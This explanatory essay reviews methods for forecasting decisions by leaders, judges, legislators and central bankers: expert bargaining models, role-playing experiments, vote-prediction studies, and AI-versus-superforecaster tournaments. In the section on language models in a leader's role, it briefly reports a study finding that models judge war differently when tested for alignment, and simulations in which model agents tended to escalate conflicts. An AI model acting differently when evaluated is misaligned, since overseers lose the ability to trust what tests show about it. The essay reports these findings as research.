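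An accuracy of 90% means little without a base rate, since governments may leave most policies roughly as they are. It is also unclear how Feder decided which predictions counted as correct. A blogger who heard Bueno de Mesquita speak complained in *experts who predict the future* (2009) that he kept citing the 90% figure but never explained where it came from.

Critics also object that experts supply the inputs, so the forecast may simply be the experts' opinion in another form. In the example, raising the president's concern from 60% to 100% lets the president beat the army and moves the forecast from 40 to 20, but an outsider would find the president's concern very hard to estimate. The bargaining may also add little, because the average of the three original positions, weighted by the last column, is 43, almost the same as the model's original forecast of 40. A fair test would compare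 the model with that average on many real decisions.

The best reply is that experts can know the facts and still combine them badly. Feder said in Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* that whenever the model and the experts disagreed, the model was right. If that is true, the computation improves on the experts' own judgment, since they had the same information. But this is one enthusiastic user's recollection, and checking it would require the full list of cases, most of which come from secret work.

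Bueno de Mesquita's published forecasts are better evidence. In a magazine profile quoted by Daily Kos (2007), he cites his papers on events that had not yet happened as a track record. About five years before Ayatollah Khomeini died in 1989, Bueno de Mesquita correctly predicted that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Rafsanjani would succeed him as Iran's leaders, a specific and unlikely outcome given that Khomeini had chosen somebody else. Science News also credits him with predicting in 1985, twelve years in advance, that China would recover Hong Kong, but Britain had already signed the handover agreement in December 1984. A few published successes cannot establish a 90% success rate when he has made more than 2,000 predictions, according to the Hoover profile.

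The model is designed for decisions that several people fight over. If one ruler has nearly all the influence, the forecast is just the position that an expert assigned to that ruler, which is what the client wanted to find out. An analyst could adapt the method by asking a language model to estimate each actor's position, influence and concern, and doing the bargaining in ordinary code. This would be better than asking the language model to play the ruler, because other people could see which estimate the forecast depended on and challenge it.

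### Disguised conflicts

In 1999 the executives of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how the managers of rival companies would behave in a newly competitive market. They ignored the result because it was so unlike what they expected, and one later said that the exercise had been right, "to our cost". Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used this story to introduce a series of experiments in which he and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong tested whether acting out a conflict predicts its result better than thinking about it.

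The role-playing experiments used descriptions of real disputes, most of them disguised. In one, Iraq and Syria were massing troops in 1975 because a new Syrian dam had reduced the flow of the Euphrates. Others included a nurses' strike, a takeover bid and an argument between managers over a new steel plant. Each forecaster read the description and chose the most likely decision from a short list. Some were students who used their own judgment, and others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. In the role-playing version, each student received one role, put on a name badge and stayed in character while the group negotiated, often for up to an hour. The group's decision was its forecast.

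*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined the results for eight conflicts. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) then tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Green and Armstrong asked students and naval postgraduates, whom they counted as experts, to consider how each party would see the situation before predicting the decision.

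| Method | Conflicts | Forecasts | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students using their own judgment | 8 | 354 | 31% | 28% |
| Game theory experts | 8 | 101 | 31% | 28% |
| Students thinking themselves into each role | 9 | 107 | 33% | 28% |
| Naval postgraduates thinking themselves into each role | 9 | 101 | 31% | 28% |
| Groups of students acting out the roles | 8 | 105 | 62% | 28% |

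Acting also had the best score in all eight conflicts. The acting groups' most common answer was right for seven of them, while the game theorists' most common answer was right for three. Game theorists with at least five years' experience were right 29% of the time, compared with 38% for the less experienced. In Green and Armstrong's separate 2007 study, experts using unaided judgment did little better than guessing.

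These differences are large, but they rest on few conflicts. Twenty groups acting out the same nurses' strike can show how reliably role-playing predicts that strike, but not how well it works on other disputes. Green and Armstrong also wrote most of the lists of options after the disputes had ended, so forecasters knew that the list included the right answer, which a real adviser would have to think of first. The game theorists were volunteers, 21 of the 558 approached for the first study, and Green found no evidence that they had built formal models. He therefore tested the judgment of game theorists more than game theory. He and Armstrong also advocate role-playing, and in 2005 Green could find no comparable research by anyone else.

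### Why imagining a role is harder than playing it

People who imagine a negotiation have to predict a sequence of moves, each of which depends on the one before. If a settlement depends on four moves and someone has a 75% chance of predicting each one correctly, they have a 32% chance of predicting all four. Different sequences can lead to the same settlement, so this calculation is only a rough illustration. People who act out the conflict don't need to predict the other side's reply, because another person gives it.

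Role-players may also acquire the real parties' biases by taking a side. Green describes an experiment in which people read identical material about a legal dispute and then estimated a fair judgment. Those assigned to the complainant's side gave different estimates from those assigned to the defendant's. One person would find it much harder to hold both sides' biases at once.

The students who acted the roles knew almost nothing about the individuals they represented. They received about a page on each role and were still right about twice as often as chance. This suggests that people's situations and jobs often determine a good deal of what they do. Role-playing does not help with a leader who would act differently from most people in the same job, which is when a client most needs a prediction about that person. Most of the decisions also came out of negotiations between groups, so even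 a perfect record on them would not show that role-playing can predict a president acting alone.

### Language models in the leader's role

A persona prompt is more like imagining a role than acting it out, because no other party responds. Giving each party its own agent and letting the agents negotiate would add responses, but if the agents are all copies of one model, they share the same training and tendencies, and the exercise may still be closer to one person imagining both sides. Experiments with people suggest that imagining a role is the weaker method, though they cannot show that the same is true of language models. Comparing a model's answers with recorded votes is a more direct test.

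*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reports a simulation in which eight agents ran imaginary countries and a separate model described the consequences of their actions. The agents tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes in ways that were hard to predict. Because the countries were imaginary, there were no real decisions to compare with the agents' choices.

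*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with teams of national security experts, who separately played through the same crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices overlapped substantially with the experts' overall, but differed on particular actions. When a model first wrote out a discussion among the team members, they agreed with one another far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to simulate a specific leader. Current models may follow such descriptions better. Even so, the study compared models with experts playing a game rather than with what a government did.

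*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgments about war change when researchers test their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. If so, an analyst who asks a model to play a general may partly be measuring how the model responds to the exercise.

Repeating Green and Armstrong's experiments with language models would also require new conflicts. The old descriptions and results have been public for two decades, so a model might identify a disguised dispute from its training data and repeat the known outcome instead of predicting it. Forecasting researchers call this leakage. A fair version would use unresolved disputes, with the options fixed in advance. Each dispute would go to a single model asked for a forecast, a single model asked to play each party, and a group of negotiating agents, ideally built on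 different models. To test whether a model can predict a particular leader, researchers would need to run each dispute twice, once with the leader's real profile and once with somebody else's. If the forecasts were equally accurate both times, the model would be relying on the situation rather than the leader's profile.

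## Tests against recorded votes of judges and officials

Courts, parliaments and some committees publish how each member votes, so researchers can test forecasts against many decisions by the same person. A US Supreme Court justice, for example, casts fifty or sixty votes a year in argued cases. But most votes are easy to predict. Legislators usually vote with their party, and the Supreme Court usually reverses the ruling it is reviewing, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual will still be right most of the time. Forecasts therefore have to beat simple rules like these, rather than the base rate.

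### Statistical models of the Supreme Court

Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, held a contest between a statistical model and legal experts during the Court's 2002 term. According to the team's shorter account, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (2004), the model was trained on the 628 cases that the same nine justices had decided together. It used only six facts about each new case, such as which appeals court it came from, what kind of party was appealing, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The 83 experts, 38 of them former Supreme Court clerks, could read whatever they liked. Both the model and the experts had to make their predictions before oral argument.

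The model got 75% of 68 case outcomes right, and the experts 59%. On the votes of single justices the two were nearly level, at 67% for the model and 68% for the experts. (The team later found a bug in its program, so the model's figures come from corrected forecasts, not the ones it first posted online.)

A forecaster can predict individual votes well but case outcomes poorly, because the majority decides the case. If the Court votes 5–4 to reverse, a forecaster who is wrong about only one justice in the majority gets the case wrong, while one who predicts a unanimous reversal gets it right with only five correct votes. The experts did best on the most ideologically extreme justices and worst on Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided close cases.

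The model did better on O'Connor, but it was crude because it used only six characteristics of each case. In 2003 the Court ruled on two University of Michigan admissions policies that took race into account, one for the law school and one for undergraduates. The cases matched on all six characteristics, so the model predicted that O'Connor would vote against both policies. She voted to uphold the law school's policy and against the undergraduate one. Although the model had learned patterns in her votes from hundreds of cases, it could not predict which of the two policies she would accept.

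Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, extended the method to about 28,000 cases and 240,000 votes between 1816 and 2015. They updated their model before each term, using only data from earlier terms. The model predicted 71.9% of votes correctly, compared with 66.2% for a rule that predicted the most common outcome of the previous ten terms. In skill-score terms, the model made about 17% fewer errors than the rule on votes, but only about 8% fewer on cases. The researchers chose the ten-term window with hindsight, which helped the rule. However, the model's advantage shrank after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

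More recently, Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on the text of about fifteen years of lower-court rulings, briefs and argument transcripts, then tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model correctly predicted more case outcomes than a website that pools people's predictions, but fewer individual votes.

| Forecaster | Period | Cases right | Single votes right |
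|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" (Katz and colleagues) | 35 recent terms | 63% | 57% |
| Legal experts (Martin and colleagues) | 2002 term | 59% | 68% |
| Six-fact model (Martin and colleagues) | 2002 term | 75% | 67% |
| Most common result of the past ten terms (Katz and colleagues) | 1816–2015 | 67.5% | 66.2% |
| Statistical model (Katz and colleagues) | 1816–2015 | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| Pooled human predictions (Stiglitz) | 2024 term | 76% | 80% |
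| Model trained on case documents (Stiglitz) | 2024 term | 82% | 74% |

The periods differ, so only rows from the same period are directly comparable. The Court now decides fifty to sixty cases a term, so the new model's six-point lead on case outcomes amounts to about three cases, which could easily be luck. The human crowd was better that term at predicting how individual justices would vote. That lead is based on about nine times as many predictions, though the nine votes in a case are far from independent.

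Stiglitz also reports that the model is well calibrated, which few earlier studies checked, but this result pools all nine justices. A single justice casts so few votes in a term that the model's accuracy on that justice has a margin of error of about twelve percentage points.

Oral argument can help predict a justice's vote. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) describes a separate model for each justice, based on patterns of questioning. The models predicted 73% of votes correctly in the terms from 1998 to 2015. Stiglitz trained the newer model with and without argument transcripts, and found that they greatly improved predictions for Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor but made little difference for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett.

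Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes*, predicted each justice's vote from the other justices' votes in the same case. Their predictions were right 77% of the time even in 5–4 decisions, but a real forecaster would not have the other justices' votes in advance.

### Language models and the justices

*Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023) trained nine small language models, each on the written opinions of one justice, and had them vote on 96 real cases. They beat random guessing, but always predicting reversal does too. Larger general-purpose models do better. Stiglitz cites a 2026 benchmark by Haim and colleagues in which such models, prompted without special training, got 76% to 82% of cases right for the 2023 term. Those decisions were public by July 2024, so the result is convincing only for models whose training data ended before then.

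In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. This was a cleaner test because all four models came out before the term opened in October 2025, so they could not have learned the decisions in training. Some of their predictions were surprisingly accurate, but much of their accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than any analysis of the case. They also predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

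The same error appeared a year earlier in a less formal test, described in Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. A popular AI model, given the briefs for each case of the 2024 term, predicted that 21% of decisions would be unanimous and 42% would be 6–3. In fact, 42% were unanimous and 15% were 6–3.

This error matters more for predictions about people than for predictions about cases. If a model predicts a 6–3 reversal and the Court reverses unanimously, the model gets the case and two thirds of the votes right, but it is wrong about the three justices it predicted would dissent. The forecast would have misled a lawyer deciding whether to spend an hour of argument on one of those three, even though it counts as correct when scored by case.

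Newer models may have less of this bias. Some developers also use persona prompts to help lawyers practice. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) describes simulated justices that ask lawyers questions. Realistic questions are useful preparation, but they do not show how a justice will vote.

### Members of the European Parliament

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much it helps a model to be told who the person is. The researchers had four language models play each of 710 members of the parliament in 47 important votes of 2024, a total of 27,770 individual votes. The full persona prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group, which is an alliance of national parties. It also included speeches about the proposal by the groups' representatives,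 with names removed.

The researchers used the weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, because 77% of the votes were "for". For each type of vote, the score combines the share of those votes the model predicted correctly with the share of its predictions of that type that were correct. It then averages the results, weighting each type by how common it is. The best persona prompt scored 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting "for".

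A simpler method captured most of that gain. It classified each group's spokesperson as for or against the proposal and predicted the same vote for everyone in the group. This scored up to 0.762. However, the method had an advantage because it used the group each speech came from, which the persona prompts left out.

The researchers then removed facts from the persona prompt, using one of the smaller models.

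| What the prompt said about the member | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always predict "for") | 0.666 |
| Name only | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| All the facts | 0.728 |

Nearly all the improvement came from giving the models the member's party or group. The name alone added little, and once the party was included, the other personal facts added almost nothing. Replacing the short list of facts with a summary of the member's Wikipedia article slightly lowered the scores of the two larger models. These results suggest that the models mostly predicted how a member of that party would vote. The model with the best score probably wasn't trained on the results of these votes, because its developer says the training data ends before the first vote in January 2024. The data may still include reports of earlier votes on similar proposals.

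In *Demographics and Democracy*, Yang, Han and Baldwin gave models a much stronger clue, the member's own speech in the debate. Their test, EuroParlVote, leaves out abstentions and contains equal numbers of votes for and against. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted 84.2% of the votes correctly. Predicting that members would follow their group's usual vote was right 65.3% of the time, so the speech clearly helped. Predicting that they would vote with their group's majority on that same vote was right 88.3% of the time, but nobody would know the majority's choice in advance.

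GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50.4%, chance level, when it was given only the topic and the member's gender and not the speech. With the speech, it was therefore mainly recognizing a position the member had just stated. It sometimes misread the speech, as when it mistook a member's sarcastic remark that the Commission never makes mistakes for support.

Testing on equal numbers of votes for and against also makes the result look better than it would in practice. In the researchers' training data, which keeps the natural mix, 88% of votes are "for". GPT-4o's published scores imply that it identified about 90% of the votes for and 79% of the votes against. With the natural mix, it would be right about 88% of the time, the same as always predicting "for". It would still be more useful for finding likely opponents, because always predicting "for" identifies none.

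### Delegates and central bankers

Delegates to the UN Security Council vote on instructions from their governments, so a test on their votes measures how well a model predicts a state's decisions. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes 17,430 such votes from 1994 to 2024. Of these, 17,020 were in favor, so always predicting yes would be right 97.6% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for yes, no and abstention. GPT-4o scored 82%, compared with 33% for always predicting yes.

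That is a large gain, but the data contain only 16 votes against, fewer than the number of vetoes Russia alone cast over the period. The researchers looked up voting records by resolution number, which vetoed drafts never receive, so the data appear to omit most of the votes a diplomat would most want to predict. A separate task, predicting whether a draft would pass, includes 98 failures. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on that task was 68%, against 50% for always predicting success. The records had also been public for years, so the model may have been trained on some of the answers.

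Simulations of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee use personas of real officials. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy for 2023 and 2024, or 15 of 16 meetings. Predicting the same rate change as at the previous meeting would have been right for 10 of them.

Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, tested a larger simulation on 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Each of twelve agents received economic data available at the time and a persona built from one member's biography, past leanings and recent speeches. The agents debated and voted, and their decision matched the committee's decision to raise, cut or hold rates in 91% of meetings. Always predicting no change would have been right in 66%. When the committee changed rates, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 66% for a simple version of the Taylor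 rule, a standard formula for setting interest rates.

Kazinnik and Sinclair also checked whether their model was reproducing decisions from its training data. It could often give past decisions when asked directly, but its average error was almost the same for meetings before its training cutoff (0.082 percentage points) as for later ones (0.091). Its largest errors were for famous emergency meetings whose results it could reproduce, which suggests that it was not simply copying them from memory.

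These scores are for the committee's decision, so errors about individual members can cancel out. If the simulation makes one governor too eager to cut rates and another too reluctant, the predicted rate may still be correct. Mechanically combining the members' separate views worked just as well as having the agents debate. The personas also included speeches in which members explained their views publicly between meetings.

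### Defections and surprises

In the EuroParlVote data, members voted with most of their group about 95% of the time. If five out of 100 members will rebel, a forecast that nobody will rebel is 95% accurate but identifies none of the rebels. A party whip would much prefer a forecast that names five likely rebels and is right about two of them, even though its three false alarms and three misses lower its accuracy to 94%.

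Kreutner and colleagues found that models given persona prompts struggled to predict when members of centrist parties would break with their group, even though the simulated members disagreed within their parties almost as much as the real ones. The best model almost never predicted an abstention, and another that predicted more of them found fewer than 10% of the real ones. Members sometimes abstain because their national party and European group want different things, and a prompt that only names both does not show which one the member is more likely to follow.

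Accuracy was also lowest for groups at the political edges. For the far-right Identity and Democracy group, the best persona prompt scored 0.529, below the 0.568 that the same model achieved by reading the spokesperson's speech. When the researchers replaced the debate with speeches arguing the opposite side, personas from the fringe groups changed their votes more often than those from the center. Real members with firm views would presumably be harder to persuade. In EuroParlVote, however, GPT-4o did better on the far right than on the far left, so the weakness may depend on the model and the text it is given.

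Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the Supreme Court's June decisions, although the Court usually issues its most controversial rulings that month. Such cases can still be predictable because they tend to divide the justices along familiar lines. Surprises occur when familiar signals are misleading. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) gives the example of *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of phone-location records. After oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment.

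### From votes to other decisions

A judge or legislator makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, under rules that fix the options and usually the date. For a court ruling, the forecaster only has to choose between "affirm" and "reverse". A head of state who is considering an attack can also delay it, scale it down, leave it to an ally or do something nobody had listed. There may be no earlier decision of the same kind to learn from, and no party line that determines the choice 95% of the time.

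The people voting in these studies also had little reason to hide their intentions. A member of parliament who speaks against a bill normally wants colleagues to believe it, and a central banker who hints at a rate cut is usually trying to prepare the markets. GPT-4o's 84% score on EuroParlVote depended on speeches of this kind. A leader planning a surprise attack has good reason to hide the plan in speeches, so a model that is good at reading stated positions would make a confident but wrong prediction.

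## Forecasting tournaments between people and machines

Courts and parliaments supply many decisions, but they are all much alike. Forecasting tournaments also cover wars, resignations, treaties and prices. The organizers write each question in advance, with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer, and every entrant gives a probability before anyone knows the outcome. A tournament is much stronger evidence than a case history because the wording leaves little room for argument and failed forecasts count towards the average score. Readers of Post's profiles, by contrast, had to decide afterwards whether a helicopter crash counted as burning out, and they saw only the cases that the CIA released.

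### Experts, analysts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He collected checkable predictions from a growing range of experts and waited to see which came true. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) sums up Tetlock's 2005 book as finding that the specialists did barely better than "dart-throwing chimps".

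The US government then paid for a tournament, which began in 2010, to find better forecasting methods. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They trained volunteers in probability, put them in teams and combined their forecasts. The volunteers with consistently excellent records became known as superforecasters. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, analyzed 694,442 of the project's forecasts, made by 9,480 people on 303 yes/no questions. Martin writes that the project was more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information, though one of Martin's two sources for this is the company that now sells superforecasters' predictions.

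The method of combining forecasts matters because a plain average is usually too cautious. Each forecaster knows only part of the evidence, and the average does not add the parts together. Martin's version gives more weight to people who have been accurate and who update often, and then pushes the weighted average $\bar p$ away from 50%:

$$\hat p = \frac{\bar p^{\,1.5}}{\bar p^{\,1.5} + (1-\bar p)^{1.5}}$$

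An average of 70% becomes 78%. Several AI forecasting systems now make a similar adjustment.

Professional analysts can also forecast well. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found both calibration and discrimination very good. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers. This finding is compatible with Tetlock's result because his experts answered different questions, and scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. Two groups can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions.

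### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from databases. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and mostly concern single events.

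In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system was the first to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions reward looking up data and working out base rates, which suit machines particularly well.

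The institute tested each gap by calculating a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Researchers usually claim a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to claim a difference, but they don't show that the two sides are equal, because a test with too few questions can produce a high p-value even when one side is better. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

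Later in the year, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, and the best AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning scored just over 61. Harford notes that a forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not. Matching superforecasters is a considerable achievement, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single event.

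Another weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but concedes that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In October Harford said those forecasts were still being gathered, so the published comparison still relied on those from 2024.

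### Head-to-head contests on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this weakness by giving people and machines the same questions at the same time. In its FutureEval contests, developers enter bots, which are programs that research and forecast without human help. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with strong records answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their answers from the bots. It then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of ten leading bots, which it picks by their results on questions the Pros did not answer.

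The bots' head-to-head score on a yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. If the bots gave an event 70%, the Pros gave it 80%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or −13.4. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
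|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, September 2026) reports that the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions in the spring contest, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros might have been almost five points better, or the bots two points better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26. That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the summer result is less precise than the spring one, although it is closer to zero.

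Even with this uncertainty, the improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be luck. The two teams' forecasts have also become more alike. The margin of error fell from almost nine points in mid-2025 to under four in spring 2026 on about the same number of questions, so the score varied much less from one question to the next. Easier questions could explain some of this. Another likely reason is that good human forecasters now use AI. De Neufville (2026) says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use it for research and to supplement their own analysis. The contests may therefore be comparing machines alone with AI-assisted people.

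A client who consults a single system should expect it to score lower than the bot team. According to Metaculus, the top bot by itself scored −4.51 against the Pro team in spring, when nine of the ten Pros individually ranked above every bot. In summer, only four Pros did. Adding bots to the team helps only up to a point. In summer the team of ten scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

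Machines have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest of about fifty questions. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring, and by August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on political and social questions, but he has since changed his mind. He had thought models lacked the judgment people get from living in the world, but now thinks human forecasters often rely on judgment because they lack the time for a proper analysis, which a machine can do in half an hour.

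### The disputed baseline

Within days, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, rejected the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its paying clients get forecasts from teams that discuss each question and keep revising their answers. The objection has some force because teams outperformed individuals in a randomized trial. But ForecastBench uses the median of 39 superforecasters' answers, which cancels some individual errors and so already provides one of the benefits of a team.

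Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's earlier reports that its Pros led "by a large margin". Those reports were out of date by September, when Metaculus published the spring results. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to doubt the machines, and the AI companies have one to promote them. Third-party contests therefore deserve more weight than either side's account of its own record.

Whether the 2024 baseline is unfair depends on how ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A forecaster who matches the market scores zero, and a negative score means the forecaster beat it. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score,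 on newer questions, is −0.0220. ForecastBench therefore compares how far each side beat the market on its own questions.

This comparison works only if the market was equally easy to beat in both sets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, found that forecasters generally do better against the market when the price is near 50%, so the mix of questions could affect the scores. Correcting for the mix barely changed the superforecasters' score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The correction doesn't rule out that prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024. If they have, Cassi had a harder market to beat than the superforecasters did, and the comparison understates how well Cassi did.

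### Forecasts that follow the market price

A more serious objection is that ForecastBench's market questions show every entrant the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can score well by repeating what other people think. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prices it had seen.

Dominus calculated what an entrant would score by submitting the market price as its forecast. In August 2026 this "copier line" was 70.93 on the Brier Index for market questions. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above it and Cassi scored 5.67 above it. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few of 527 forecasters will look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters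 came closest, and each would be significantly better than the price if tested alone.

The superforecasters had the same prices, and some referred to them in their reasoning, so the objection does not undermine the claim of parity. But it does mean that the two sides are equal at improving slightly on a price that many other people have already worked out. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, leaving little room for improvement.

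ForecastBench also tested its own simpler models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it, still below the copier line, and 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%. Unlike the best systems, these models could not search for news, so the result does not show how Cassi would do without a price. But it suggests that forecasts about an obscure minister or a private negotiation may be unreliable, because there is usually no market for such questions.

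A Financial Times test, described by Good Judgment, shows how this dependence can limit a system that does search. The newspaper compared an AI forecaster with the market and with superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did no better or worse than the market, and in explaining one forecast it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A client who can already see the market price gains nothing from a forecast that repeats it. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the probability at 100% and the market at a little over 90%, while the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. However, one confident success is weak evidence, and the account comes from the superforecasters' employer.

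This objection applies less to FutureEval because the bots cannot see the Pros' answers, though some may find prices for similar questions elsewhere. Its results are therefore better evidence that machines can produce good forecasts on their own.

### How outcomes leak into tests

Live tournaments are slow, so developers often test a system on past events, asking it to forecast as if it did not know the outcome. These tests are prone to leakage. Paleka and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information about the outcome can reach the model even when developers try to keep it out.

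A model tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training, and its stated training cutoff is not always reliable. Searches can also reveal outcomes. A search limited to pages from before June may still return a page that was published in May and updated in July. The choice of questions can give the answer away too. If a developer in December 2026 collects questions that have already been settled, and one asks whether a certain president will resign before 2030, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be settled until 2030. A system that notices this can answer correctly without knowing anything about the president.

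Telling a model to ignore later information does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models instructed to disregard everything after a certain date with models that really had no later information, and found a 52% gap in their Brier scores. This resembles hindsight bias in people, who also struggle to recover their earlier uncertainty once they know what happened. A developer who asks a model to forget that a leader went to war and then forecast the leader's decision is likely to get an impressive answer because the model still uses information about the outcome.

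Even careful developers have trouble keeping outcomes out of the search results their systems read. On ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters, but its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. A system reads many results for each question. If it read fifty, and leaks were spread evenly, it would see at least one leak on more than half of its questions. Leaks probably cluster on a few heavily reported events, so the true share would be lower. The safest remedy is to ask about events that have not happened yet, as ForecastBench and FutureEval do.

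### A war that began after training

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. The researchers chose eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March, including the first strikes, the damage to the Natanz nuclear site and Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader. For each moment, they gave the models only news that was already public and asked three to five questions, 42 in all, whose answers they could later check.

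The models often reasoned from incentives, deterrence and military costs rather than political rhetoric, and some predicted escalation before the fighting started. They were most reliable on economic and logistical questions, where physical constraints limit what can happen. They were less consistent on political signaling, unstable leadership and interactions among many parties. Over the eleven moments, their overall account of the conflict changed from quick containment to a long war of attrition.

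The difference between economics and politics matters for predicting individuals. If Qatar stops producing gas, a model can work out from public facts which buyers will run short. But who will lead Iran, or whether that leader will apologize to neighboring countries, depends on the choices of a few people whose reasons are mostly private.

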